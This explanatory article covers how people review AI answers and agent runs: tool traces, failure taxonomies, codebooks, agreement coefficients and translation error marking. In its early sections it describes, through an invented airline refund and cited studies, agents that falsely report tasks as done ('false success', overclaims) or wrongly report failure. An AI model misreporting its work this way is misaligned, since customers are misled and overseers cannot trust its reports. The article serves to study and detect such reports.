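# Human review of AI responses and agent runs: templates, failure categories, agreement between reviewers, and checking reports against tool traces

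## What a reviewer sees and has to decide

In human review of AI output, people read what a language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude) produces and label it. A label may record whether an answer is correct, which of two answers is better, what went wrong, or whether the model's account of its own work is true. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes human grading as "gold standard quality" but slow and expensive. Developers therefore hand much of the grading to code and other models, and have people check how well those graders do.

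Earlier models were usually tested with one prompt and one reply, and a reviewer could judge the reply by reading it. Reading the reply is not enough when the model is an agent, meaning one that calls outside software in a loop to carry out a task. An agent may take dozens of steps that nobody watches and then write a paragraph about them. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, point out that this paragraph often becomes the main account of what changed, both for the person who asked for the work and for any other agent that continues it. A reviewer who reads only the paragraph also has to rely on the agent's account.

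### The records a run leaves behind

A model response is the text a model writes in reply to a message. If a customer asks an airline's chatbot how many bags a ticket includes, the response is nearly all there is to review. The reviewer reads the question and the answer, and perhaps looks up the baggage rules.

To change a customer's booking, the model needs a tool, which is a function in other software that the model can request. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model never runs anything on its own. It writes a structured request, other software carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The model then either makes another request or writes its final answer. An agent run is one attempt at a task, from the customer's request through this loop to the closing message. The model can write "I have sent the email" at any point in the run, even if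 no tool has sent it.

The request, or tool call, contains the tool's name, its inputs, such as a booking number or an amount of money, and an identifier that links it to its result. The result may be data, a confirmation or an error. When a tool fails, the run should end as it does in an example from Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, where a weather service is down, the result is flagged as an error, and the model apologises to the user and explains that it could not get the weather.

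A tool trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's tool calls and their results, and is usually part of a larger log. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) also counts the instructions, the model's written reasoning, timestamps and error codes as log material. Any of these can help a reviewer work out why an agent did something, but the calls and results matter most for working out what it did.

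System state is what the databases, files and outside services contain at a given moment, especially after the run has ended. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a well-known test of customer-service agents, uses a mock airline and a mock shop, each with its own databases, and a language model that plays the customer. The agent can read or change the databases only through tool calls, and the customer can see neither the databases nor the tool calls. Real customers are mostly in the same position and instead get the final report, which is the agent's closing statement about what it did and what resulted.

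These records differ in who wrote them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) separates the text an agent writes, such as its plan and report, from the log of the calls it executed. Even within that log, the model writes only the requests, and other software writes the results. Reviewers rely on results and system state because the agent did not write them.

### An invented refund

In an invented case, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a booking and refund the $240 fare. The agent calls the cancellation tool successfully, but its call to the refund tool returns an error. It then tells the customer that the booking is cancelled, the refund is processed and a confirmation email is on its way. Afterwards, the airline's database shows a cancelled booking and no refund, and the records contain nothing about an email.

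*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses the term "false success" for runs in which an agent announces that it has completed a task but the system state shows otherwise. Its opening example is an airline agent that announces a $686 refund when the database has no record of one.

The task failed because the customer wanted a cancellation and a refund but got only the cancellation. A reviewer could reasonably want to mark this as half done, but many tests don't give partial credit. In τ-bench, a cancelled booking with no refund scores 0, because the score is the product of two numbers, each 0 or 1. One is for whether the final database is identical to the expected one, and the other is for whether the agent's messages contained the information the customer needed.

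Success needs a stated standard, though, and the database isn't always enough. Yao and colleagues note that an agent could make the right change without first getting the customer's confirmation, which their shop's policy requires, and still get full marks. Conversely, Anthropic says its model Opus 4.5 once failed a flight-booking task in a successor to τ-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off than the official solution did.

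A reviewer's judgment of whether the response was good depends heavily on what they can see. The agent's message covers both of the customer's requests and is clear and reassuring. The same Anthropic guide outlines a grading scheme for a refund conversation, and its criteria include whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. Our message could do well on those points. But another criterion is whether the response is based on what the agent's policy lookup returned, which a reviewer can't judge from the message alone.

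A false message is surely a bad response for the customer, however nicely it reads, because a person who believes the refund has gone through stops asking for it. This is a reason to ask about truth separately. If the form has only a single overall grade, a reviewer who has opened the trace might give the message a 1 because the refund never happened, while another who has read only the conversation gives it a 5 for clarity and tone. These reviewers answered different questions using different evidence, but their grades look like a difference in taste.

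The report was false, since there was no refund. To find this out, the reviewer has to compare the agent's sentence with the error in the trace and the missing refund record in the database. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) uses "overclaim" for a statement that fails when checked against the agent's own tool records, and distinguishes it from a hallucination, which people judge against the input or general knowledge. The distinction matters for blame because the error message was already in the agent's context, so the agent didn't lack any fact it needed.

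### How the answers come apart

In a second version of the run, only the last message is different. The agent writes that it cancelled the booking, that the refund failed with an error, and that the customer should contact the refunds desk. The database is the same as before and the task has still failed, but everything in the report is true. Advani calls this an honest failure. The response is also arguably about as good as the situation allowed. If the agent had written only "cancel OK, refund error", the report would still be true, but the response would be poor.

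If the refund goes through but the agent wrongly tells the customer that it refunded $420, the task has succeeded but the report is false. Yang and colleagues found a real case like this among coding agents. An agent created four new to-do files and saved them properly, but it reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14, when the correct number was 10.

Agents can also report that an attempt failed when it succeeded. *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots by writing code, calls this an "underclaim". In the airline case, the agent would tell the customer that the refund had failed when it had gone through, and a staff member might then pay it a second time.

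So a reviewer cannot infer one answer from another. This mistake is most tempting when the agent really did much of the work. In the invented run, the agent did cancel the booking, and a reviewer who confirms that may well assume the sentence about the refund is also true.

### Three claims, three verdicts

The final report contains three claims, each a statement that someone could check. A reviewer would not judge all three the same way, so the report as a whole can't be called true or false.

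| Claim in the final report | Tool trace | Database after the run | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The booking is cancelled | Cancellation call, success | Booking marked cancelled | Supported |
| The refund is processed | Refund call, error | No refund | Contradicted |
| A confirmation email is on its way | No email call | Nothing about an email | Not settled |

The cancellation is easy to judge because two records agree. The refund is harder to judge from the trace alone, because an error result does not always mean that nothing happened. A payment service can carry out the instruction and then lose the connection before it replies. With only the trace, a careful reviewer would suspect the claim but could not confirm that it was false. The missing refund in the database confirms it, provided that refunds appear in that database and the reviewer checked after any posting delay.

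The email is the hard one to judge, because the lack of a record doesn't by itself show that no email was sent. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives three verdicts for the claims that organisations make about their agents (supported, contradicted and undecidable). An absence contradicts a claim only if the record that should hold the missing item is complete for the period in question. In a worked case constructed for teaching, a firm's policy is that a person must approve every outgoing email with an attachment. One email went out, and the approval server's log, which is complete for the relevant time, contains no approval for it, so the firm's claim is contradicted. The reviewer finds no approval for another email either, but the log for the relevant hour disappeared when the firm moved its storage, so the verdict is undecidable.

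In the airline case, the agent wrote that an email was on its way to the customer, and whether a reviewer can check this depends on where emails are recorded. If the mail server logs every outgoing message and its log for that day has nothing addressed to the customer, the claim is false. But a separate booking system that the reviewer cannot access may email customers automatically after each cancellation. The trace then shows only that the agent did not send an email with its own tools, which does not contradict the claim, because the agent never wrote that it had sent the email itself.

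The reviewer also has to decide whether the agent had grounds for its claim about the email. Yang and colleagues distinguish claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that go beyond what the evidence establishes, and note that a lack of support does not by itself make a claim false. A reviewer may therefore fault the agent for making an unsupported claim without asserting that the email does not exist. How strict to be about support is a matter of judgement. In one of their cases, an agent reported that an installation command had generated a certain file, though it never looked for the file afterwards. The annotators accepted the claim because the file had been absent before, the installation had succeeded, and the command normally writes that file. By the same reasoning, the agent's claim about the email is a fair inference if its instructions state that every cancellation triggers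 one. If nothing of the kind appears anywhere, the agent has presented a guess as fact.

A reviewer who can only choose "true" or "false" would have to leave all this out. "Not settled" is a valid answer, and it is more useful when the reviewer notes which record would settle the question. Zhao and colleagues require the auditor to name that record.

### Forms, categories and labels

Reviewers fill in a review template, the form that holds the questions, the permitted answers and the instructions. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) used a short template for agents that operate websites. Its three questions were whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it kept repeating the same actions. Experts answered them for 1,302 runs, producing 3,906 yes-or-no labels. A template can only catch problems that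 its questions cover. None of these questions concerns whether the closing report is true, so the airline run and the run that ended with the honest message would most likely both get three noes.

A bare "failed" also leaves out what went wrong. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares a coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error with one that fails by deleting an entire branch of the code, and both get the same mark. To tell such cases apart, reviewers use a failure taxonomy, a defined set of categories for what went wrong. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides one for teams of cooperating agents, with 14 kinds of failure in three groups.

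Category names alone aren't enough to get two reviewers to apply a taxonomy the same way, so they also need a codebook, which contains written definitions, examples and boundary rules. The format comes from interview research and is older than language models. *The Impact of Cybervictimization on the Self-Management of Chronic Conditions*, a study based on interviews, describes a typical entry: a label, a brief description, where to use it, where not to use it, and an example from the data. An entry for the airline might have the label "contradicted completion claim". Reviewers would use it when the agent states that an action is complete but the system state shows that it is not, with the $240 refund as the example. They would not use it when the relevant record is missing, so the email would not get this label.

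Some of the resulting labels become reference labels, the ones that people treat as correct when they score something else against them. How many people it takes to make one depends on the question. Dubois and colleagues think a single careful person can be enough where the answer is a matter of fact, as with the refund, and want several raters for matters such as tone, where people will disagree. (The usual measure of how far two raters agree, after a correction for chance, is Cohen's kappa.)

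Developers use labels to score models and to find faults worth fixing. They can also use labels in training, for instance to penalise an agent for side effects. They use reference labels to check model judges, which are language models that label the output of other models.

A solution that reviewers are told to treat as correct can still be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues rechecked the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of them, including official solutions that conflicted with the airline policy the agents had to follow. With those tasks removed, the average share of tasks that an agent got right in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

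## Agreement statistics and how they mislead

If two reviewers label the same 100 agent runs and give the same label on 90, their percent agreement is 90%. This number is easy to understand and is still the first one to ask for. But between the 1950s and the 1970s, researchers who sorted interview answers and psychiatric diagnoses into categories came to think that it overstated how well they agreed. AI evaluators now report the statistics those researchers invented.

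### Agreement by luck

Two reviewers who picked labels at random would agree about half the time with two labels and a third of the time with three. William Scott objected in 1955 that percent agreement therefore favours schemes with few categories.

Uneven categories make the problem worse, as Artstein and Poesio show in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), a survey of these statistics for people who label text. If 95% of agents' final reports are true, and two careless reviewers each mark 95% of them "true" at random, both choose "true" on 90.25% of the reports (0.95 × 0.95) and both choose "false" on 0.25%. They agree on 90.5% without reading anything, so a team with 90% agreement on such data would be doing slightly worse than chance.

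The usual remedy has the same form in several statistics:

(Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

Ao is the observed agreement and Ae is the agreement expected by chance. The top of the fraction is how much the reviewers' agreement exceeded chance, and the bottom is the most it could have exceeded chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance level and negative for anything worse. The statistics differ in how they define "by chance" when calculating Ae.

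### Which coefficient fits which labels

Scott's pi (1955) assumes that if both reviewers were guessing, one would use each label as often as the other. Each category's estimated rate, p, is its share of all the labels from both reviewers. Ae is the sum of p² over the categories.

Jacob Cohen's kappa (1960) estimates chance agreement from each reviewer's own rates, by multiplying the two reviewers' shares for each category and adding up the products.

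In one of Artstein and Poesio's examples, two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests and agree on 70. One calls 30 statements and the other 40. Pi uses the pooled rate of 35% and comes to 0.341, while kappa uses the separate rates and comes to 0.348. The gap is usually about this small, but pi concerns how well a labelling procedure would work whoever applied it, while kappa concerns these two people. Artstein and Poesio prefer pi and its relatives for testing a procedure, because most projects measure agreement on a small sample and then have one person label each remaining item.

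Neither suits ordered grades, because both treat a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Cohen's *Weighted kappa* (1968) gives every pair of labels a weight, normally 0 for identical labels and more for worse disagreements:

weighted kappa = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average weight of the disagreements that occurred, and De is the average expected if each reviewer had assigned grades at random, using each grade at their own usual rate. The team has to choose the weights, ideally before labeling starts. A common choice is the gap between the two grades, or its square, which makes large disagreements count for much more. Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, found by simulation that weighted kappa needs at least 20 to 100 cases, depending on the size of the scale.

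Fleiss' kappa (1971) measures agreement among three or more reviewers by comparing their labels in pairs. If two reviewers mark a run "failed" and a third marks it "passed", one of the three pairs agrees, so the run scores 1/3. Ao is the average of these scores, and Ae is again the sum of p², with p calculated from all reviewers' labels combined. Despite its name, this statistic extends Scott's pi. When a paper reports "kappa" for several reviewers, it is often this statistic, but it's worth checking.

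Klaus Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of these statistics. It has the same form as weighted kappa, 1 − Do/De, but De is the average distance between labels drawn from the whole data set, regardless of reviewer. Alpha works with any number of reviewers, any sensible measure of distance, and missing labels, because it uses whatever pairs exist. If only two of five reviewers labeled a run, that run contributes one pair, and a run with a single label contributes nothing. For unordered categories with no missing labels, alpha and Fleiss' kappa are almost identical.

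| Labels to compare | Suitable statistic | Assumption about chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers, unordered categories | Cohen's kappa or Scott's pi | Separate rates (kappa) or shared rates (pi) |
| Two reviewers, ordered grades | Weighted kappa | Separate rates |
| Three or more reviewers, same number of labels on every item | Fleiss' kappa | Shared rates |
| Any number of reviewers, with gaps, grades or sets of labels | Krippendorff's alpha | Shared rates |

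### Kappa worked through

A table in *CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the arithmetic. The paper tested whether coding agents can write programs that scan software for security flaws. These programs issue warnings, and someone has to decide which are false alarms. The table compares a model judge's verdicts on 100 warnings with the majority vote of three people. The calculation is the same as it would be for two individual reviewers.

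| | People: false alarm | People: real flaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: false alarm | 21 | 3 | 24 |
| Judge: real flaw | 2 | 74 | 76 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

The judge and the people agree on 21 + 74 = 95 warnings, so Ao is 0.95. The judge chose "false alarm" on 24% of the warnings and the people on 23%, so the probability that both would choose it by chance is 0.24 × 0.23 = 0.055. For "real flaw" it is 0.76 × 0.77 = 0.585. Ae is the sum, 0.640, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.640) / (1 − 0.640), or about 0.86.

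Another 100 warnings would have given a slightly different figure. For a large sample, an approximate standard error is

√(Ao(1 − Ao) / n) / (1 − Ae)

where n is the number of items. Here it is 0.0218 / 0.360, or about 0.061. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of about 0.74 to 0.98.

Even that interval is a little too narrow, because the formula treats the 100 warnings as unrelated. They came from 80 tasks, 20 of which supplied two warnings each, and if a piece of code is confusing, both of its warnings are probably hard to judge. The usual solution is a bootstrap, which means repeatedly sampling tasks with replacement, recalculating kappa for each sample, and seeing how much it varies. This requires the individual labels, not just the four totals.

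The same study can be used to work through Fleiss' kappa, since the three people labelled every warning separately before the vote. They were unanimous on 93 warnings and split two to one on 7, so Ao is (93 + 7 × 1/3) / 100 = 0.953. In the published counts, 68 of their 300 labels were "false alarm", so p is 0.227 for that category and 0.773 for the other, and Ae is 0.649. Kappa is therefore 0.867, which matches the figure He and colleagues report.

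### Same agreement, different kappa

In 1990 Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described what people now call the kappa paradox or the prevalence problem, in which kappa is low even though reviewers agree on nearly everything. Two invented sets of 100 runs show how this happens. In both, two reviewers answer the question "Is the final report false?"

| | Both yes | Only first yes | Only second yes | Both no | Agreement | Kappa |
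|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 48 | 2 | 2 | 48 | 96% | 0.92 |
| Set B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 95 | 96% | 0.31 |

In set A, each reviewer says yes half the time, so the agreement expected by chance (Ae) is 0.5 and kappa is 0.46 / 0.5 = 0.92. In set B, each says yes on only 3 of the 100 runs, so Ae is 0.03² + 0.97² = 0.942 and kappa is 0.018 / 0.058 = 0.31. The reviewers disagree on four runs in each set, but kappa is lower in set B because chance alone would produce only about 6 mismatches there, compared with 50 in set A.

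Set B's kappa is also nearly useless as an estimate. The simple formula gives an interval from about −0.35 to 0.97, and a more exact formula gives −0.18 to 0.81. The intervals are this wide because a single label can change kappa so much. Kappa would have been 0.56 if the second reviewer had said yes to one more of the runs the first had flagged, and −0.02 if the second reviewer had said no to the one run they both flagged. In set A, changing one label moves kappa by about 0.02.

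Artstein and Poesio think the low kappa is fair. They show that when one category is rare, kappa is roughly the share of one reviewer's rare labels that the other reviewer also gave. In set B, each reviewer marked three reports as false but they had only one in common, so the share is a third. That matters to anyone relying on these reviewers to catch false reports, and the 96% agreement doesn't show it.

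A milder version appears in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which studies what agents do when someone falsely accuses them of a mistake. Two reviewers judged whether each of its 365 test tasks was ready for release. They agreed on 340 (93.2%), and kappa was 0.64. These figures imply that Ae was about 0.81. If the decision was a plain yes or no and both reviewers gave the rarer answer equally often, each gave it to about 39 tasks, and they shared about 26 of those. So when one reviewer gave the rarer answer, the other agreed about two thirds of the time, which is decent but much less reassuring than 93%. The simple interval for kappa is about 0.50 to 0.78, and it is probably too narrow because the reviewers worked in batches of two tasks.

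The choice of sample can also raise kappa. In the same study, two experts sorted 60 agent runs into six types of outcome, such as resisting the accusation on good evidence or giving in and damaging the work. They agreed on 90% of the runs, and kappa was 0.88, about what that level of agreement gives when all six types are equally common. The researchers had picked the runs to cover all six types, but the mix under ordinary testing was very different. For the model Claude Sonnet 5, about 86% of runs were of one type. With that mix, 90% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.62.

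Combining different questions has a similar effect. He and colleagues' headline kappa of 0.85 pools six comparisons, including the table of warnings. Calculated separately, the six kappas range from 0.76 to 0.86 and average 0.82. Pooling raises the figure without any extra matches, because "yes" is rare for some questions and common for others, so the combined answers are closer to an even split. The separate figures, which the paper also reports, are more informative.

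### The dispute over AC1

Some statisticians think kappa is the wrong tool for data like set B. In *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa*, Gwet describes its values as "unduly low" when raters almost fully agree. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) warns that readers often take such values to mean no agreement.

Kappa's Ae is the agreement expected if reviewers guess on every item. For the alternative, AC1, Gwet assumes that they guess only on some hard items, and that these items must be rare if almost everything ends up in one category. For two categories, with p as the average share of yes labels, the chance agreement is 2p(1 − p). In set B that is 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.058, so AC1 is (0.96 − 0.058) / (1 − 0.058), or about 0.96.

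So the same 100 pairs of labels give 0.31 or 0.96, depending on the coefficient. The two chance figures, 0.942 and 0.058, add up to 1, as they always do when there are two labels and both reviewers use them at the same rates. The gap between the coefficients grows as the labels become more lopsided. In set A, where the labels are evenly split, both coefficients are 0.92.

The argument for AC1 is that if the same reviewers labeled the runs in set B again, nearly all the labels would be the same. A team that wants a rough idea of how noisy its labels are might reasonably care about that. Labels can also be accurate when kappa is low. If 97% of reports are true, a reviewer who marks every report "true" is right 97% of the time.

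That last point is also the argument against AC1. In the version of set B where one reviewer finds three false reports and the other finds two different ones, kappa falls to −0.02, while AC1 only falls from 0.96 to 0.95. AC1 is therefore a poor guide to whether reviewers can recognise false reports, since it barely changes when all agreement on them disappears. It also adds little to percent agreement here, so kappa seems the better warning when reviewers are looking for rare faults. But a kappa of 0.31 with an interval that wide doesn't establish that the reviewers are bad.

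Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed reporting agreement separately for yes and for no. Agreement on yes is twice the number of shared yeses divided by the total number of yeses from both reviewers. In set B this is 2/6, or 33%, and the same calculation for no gives 190/194, or 98%. These percentages are easier to interpret than either coefficient. They would also help in studies such as *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which reports percent agreement instead of kappa because its classes were so uneven.

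None of this makes up for having only three or four false reports in the sample. A team that wants to know whether its reviewers can spot them needs to add more and state that it did, because a higher share of false reports will raise kappa.

### Several labels on one run

A run can go wrong in more than one way. Suppose one reviewer labels a run "contradicted completion claim" and "repeated actions", and another gives it only the first label. If only an exact match counts as agreement, the reviewers disagree completely, which seems too harsh.

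One solution is to treat each category as its own yes-or-no question and calculate a kappa for each, which shows which definitions need work. Artstein and Poesio cite an early experiment in which people could give an utterance in a conversation several functions at once. The coefficient was 0.76 for marking answers and 0.15 for marking a speaker's commitment to do something. Averaging the two would have hidden how little people agreed on commitments. But most categories are rare, so with a scheme like Cemri and colleagues' 14 kinds of failure, some kappas will depend on a handful of runs and be as unstable as the one in set B.

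The other solution is to treat each reviewer's labels as a set and use alpha with a distance between sets. The Jaccard distance is 1 minus the number of shared labels divided by the number of distinct labels the two reviewers used. In the example this is 1 − 1/2, or 0.5. The Dice distance is 1 minus twice the number of shared labels divided by the total number of labels the two reviewers gave, which here is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. If neither reviewer labels a fault, both sets are empty and either formula divides zero by zero, so it is sensible to count the run as full agreement.

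The choice of distance can noticeably change alpha. Artstein and Poesio had 18 people link words that referred to the same thing in a dialogue, and compared the resulting groups of words as sets. For the same labels, alpha was 0.642 with Jaccard, 0.654 with a distance that Rebecca Passonneau designed for this purpose, and 0.691 with Dice. For a failure taxonomy, the kappas for each category are probably more useful to publish, with an alpha beside them if a single figure is necessary.

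### The step where a run went wrong

The standard statistics can also fail badly when reviewers have to identify where a run went wrong. Suppose a run has 50 steps, and one reviewer picks step 25 while the other picks step 26. If each step is labeled "error" or "no error", they agree on 48 of the 50 steps, which is again 96% agreement, but kappa is −0.02. Both figures would be the same if they had picked steps 3 and 47.

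People who divide texts into topics have the same difficulty. They mostly agree on the bulk of each segment but differ over exactly where it starts, as Artstein and Poesio note. In one of their constructed examples, two people place a single boundary one utterance apart in a text of 50 utterances, and the coefficient is 0.65. With finer segments, they disagree on three times as many utterances, but the coefficient rises to 0.75 because boundaries are less rare.

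Measuring disagreement as the number of steps between labels treats 25 and 26 as close and 3 and 47 as far apart, but it can make agreement look too high. Alpha divides by the typical distance between labels across the whole data set, which can be very large. Artstein and Poesio asked people to mark the stretch of dialogue that a word such as "that" referred to. When they counted positions from the start of the dialogue, alpha was 0.998 for where the stretch began. When they counted from the word itself, alpha was 0.167 for the beginning and 0.122 for the end. Everyone had chosen a stretch near the word, so their labels were close together relative to the length of the dialogue, even though they agreed on little else.

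The same mistake is easy to make with long agent runs. If errors are spread evenly over steps 1 to 500 and two reviewers always place the error 20 steps apart, alpha with squared distances is about 0.99. Most people debugging the agent would not call that near-perfect agreement. It is clearer to report the share of runs on which the reviewers chose exactly the same step, the share on which they were within, say, two steps, and the lengths of the runs.

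Some of these disagreements come from unclear instructions, not from a lack of care or skill. In the invented refund run, one reviewer might mark the refund call that returned an error, and another might mark the closing message, where the agent reported the refund as processed. Both are real faults, so the instructions have to specify whether reviewers should mark the first thing that went wrong or the first thing the agent did wrong.

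### Bands and thresholds

In 1977, J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed a scale that is still used to judge whether an agreement statistic is good. Agreement is poor below 0, slight up to 0.2, fair up to 0.4, moderate up to 0.6, substantial up to 0.8, and almost perfect above that. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary.

Landis and Koch's bands don't work well for the cases here. Agreement on Set B is "fair", but its interval runs from poor to almost perfect. Agreement in the false-alarm table is "almost perfect", but its interval starts in "substantial". The experts' 90% agreement on 60 runs is "almost perfect" with one mix of runs and barely "substantial" with another. Agreement on the release decisions, at 0.64, is "substantial" but would fail the stricter convention Krippendorff proposed for content analysis, in which 0.8 is good and 0.67 is the minimum for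 even a tentative conclusion. Krippendorff later called even 0.8 a pretty low standard.

A team can also reach a higher agreement band without labelling any better, for example by merging categories afterwards. In a study of French word meanings that Artstein and Poesio describe, agreement on nouns rose from about 0.45 to 0.86 after the researcher grouped similar meanings together. Merging may be sensible, but the rise means that the original distinctions were not reliable, and merging labels afterwards isn't the same as testing people on the simpler scheme.

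In Artstein and Poesio's experience, only values above 0.8 ensured labels of reasonable quality, but they doubt that one cutoff suits every purpose, and some useful collections of labelled text reached only about 0.7. It seems better to consider how much harm a wrong label would do. A good deal of random disagreement is tolerable if the labels will rank two models that are 30 points apart, but probably not if a single label decides whether a customer gets $240 back.

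In 2008, Dennis Reidsma and Jean Carletta simulated training models on imperfect labels and found that agreement coefficients predicted the results poorly. A model can often learn well from very noisy labels if the errors have no pattern. But if one reviewer always scores apologetic messages higher, the model can learn that habit, even when overall agreement is high.

### Agreement and truth

High agreement is evidence that the reviewers understand the instructions in the same way and would probably label the next batch consistently. Artstein and Poesio call this reliability. Validity is whether the labels capture what they are supposed to. It depends on reliability, since reviewers who contradict each other can't all be right, unless the question doesn't fit the material. But reviewers who share a prejudice can agree completely and still be wrong.

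Reviewers of agent runs can easily be in perfect agreement and still be wrong. Suppose two reviewers judge whether each refund went through by reading the customer's conversation with the airline, without access to the database. If they both believe the agent's closing message, they will give identical labels to every run. Kappa will be exactly 1 as long as some messages report a failure, but every invented refund will be labeled incorrectly. A third reviewer who sees the same information would only make the result look more reliable.

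Agreement also means much less if the reviewers weren't working separately. Krippendorff requires a reliability test to have written instructions that are complete before labelling starts, clear criteria for choosing the reviewers, and no consultation between them. Teams often break all three requirements by adding rules as odd cases turn up, discussing the hard ones, and using colleagues who have worked on the project for months and know what the lead researcher wants. These colleagues may agree because of what they know about the project, so their kappa doesn't show that a newcomer could follow the same instructions. Artstein and Poesio accept that difficult judgments sometimes need experts, but think the test should then show that other experts of the same kind would agree.

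Discussion is still a good way to settle the final label, provided that the team calculates agreement from the labels reviewers gave before talking. He et al. did this with their three annotators, who also couldn't see the judge's verdicts or which model had written the code.

### What to report

The confusion table, which counts how often each combination of the two reviewers' labels occurred, is the most useful result a study can publish. When two reviewers use unordered categories, readers can calculate agreement, pi, kappa and AC1 from the table in a few minutes. They can also see whether the reviewers agreed on any of the rare cases. A kappa value alone isn't enough to reconstruct the table. With more than two reviewers, the equivalent is a list of how many votes each item got for each label.

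Next to the table, the study should name the statistic, state any weights or distance it uses, and give its interval. If several items came from the same task or run, the interval should account for that. The study should also state how many people labelled each item, how the team chose the items, what the reviewers could see, whether they worked alone from written instructions, and whether the figures come from before or after any discussion.

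For set B, that might read: "Two reviewers, working separately from the same written instructions, labelled 100 randomly chosen runs. They agreed on 96. Each found three false reports, and they had one in common. Cohen's kappa was 0.31, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.81." A reader would then know not to rely on these reviewers to catch false reports until someone had tested them on many more.

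## Templates for judging written answers

The questions on a review template affect which faults reviewers find and how often they agree. Many arguments about templates for chatbots began in machine translation, where people were grading computer-written text in the 1960s.

### Marking errors in translations

Reviewers used to grade translations mostly by ranking them or scoring each one. But a score of 70 out of 100 doesn't show what was wrong, and two reviewers can give the same score for different reasons. In 2014, Arle Lommel, Hans Uszkoreit and Aljoscha Burchardt described Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which reviewers list the errors and a formula turns the list into a score.

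Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, ran what was then the largest test of MQM, on news translations from English into German and from Chinese into English. Reviewers highlighted the faulty words and gave each error a severity and a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style. A major error, which may mislead the reader, carried a penalty of 5 points. A minor error, which is noticeable but leaves the meaning intact, carried 1 point, or 0.1 if it was in punctuation. A neutral mark recorded a matter of taste and carried no penalty. Reviewers marked up to five errors per segment (usually about a sentence), and could instead give a hopelessly garbled segment a single penalty of 25 points.

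Suppose an airline's German notice promises a refund within 14 days to passengers who did not board. The English translation reads "You receive the refund within 40 days, as far as you did not board", with no full stop. Three reviewers might mark it like this:

| Error | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "40 days" instead of 14 | Accuracy, major: 5 | Accuracy, major: 5 | Accuracy, minor: 1 |
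| "as far as" instead of "provided that" | Style, minor: 1 | Not marked | Style, minor: 1 |
| Missing full stop | Punctuation, minor: 0.1 | Not marked | Not marked |
| Total | 6.1 | 5 | 2 |

The segment's score is the average, about 4.4, where 0 is perfect. All three reviewers spotted the wrong number, and nearly all of the gap between A's and C's scores comes from how severe they rated that error. C chose the wrong severity, because "40 days" would mislead a customer.

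Choosing the weights also requires judgment. MQM's guidelines suggested 1 point for a minor error, 10 for a major one and 100 for a critical one. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and settled on 5, which kept the ranking of translation systems stable while still showing differences between them. They dropped the critical level because what counts as critical depends on how people will use the text. A company that reviews its own refund notices knows how people will use them, so it should probably include a critical level.

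The organisers of WMT, an annual translation contest, had already ranked these systems using crowd workers (people paid to do small online tasks) for Chinese and a mix of researchers and translators for German. Professional translators using MQM ranked them very differently. One of the three human translations into German came last of ten in the contest but third under MQM, behind the other two human translations.

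Much of this improvement seems to have come from the reviewers' expertise rather than the template. Freitag and colleagues also had a separate group of professionals grade the same translations on a plain scale from 0 to 6, and their rankings mostly matched the MQM ones. When crowd workers used that scale, their average scores for the ten German translations ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' averages ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. The error list helped more when two systems were close in quality, and it gave developers specific errors to fix. About a third of all the errors in German were mistranslations.

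The professionals still differed in strictness. Among the six who reviewed translations from Chinese, the average penalty per segment ranged from 3.50 to 6.27 points. This probably did little harm to the ranking, because each reviewer had about the same number of segments from every system. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports agreement of about 0.58 for German and 0.41 for Chinese between pairs of MQM reviewers, well above the figures for simpler scales.

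### Checking an answer against its source

Many chatbot answers draw on a document, such as a web page or a company's policy, and a reviewer can check whether the document supports them. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes a test for this called "attributable to identified sources". A statement passes if a reader would accept it with the words "according to the source" in front.

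Rashkin and colleagues asked reviewers two yes-or-no questions. The first was whether they could understand everything the answer conveyed. The researchers hid the source for this question because reviewers might have used it to fill in whatever the answer left unclear. In one example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, and then how old he was when it came out. The reply "he was 25 years old" is clear from the conversation, but "the band was The Beatles" would not be, because nobody had mentioned a band.

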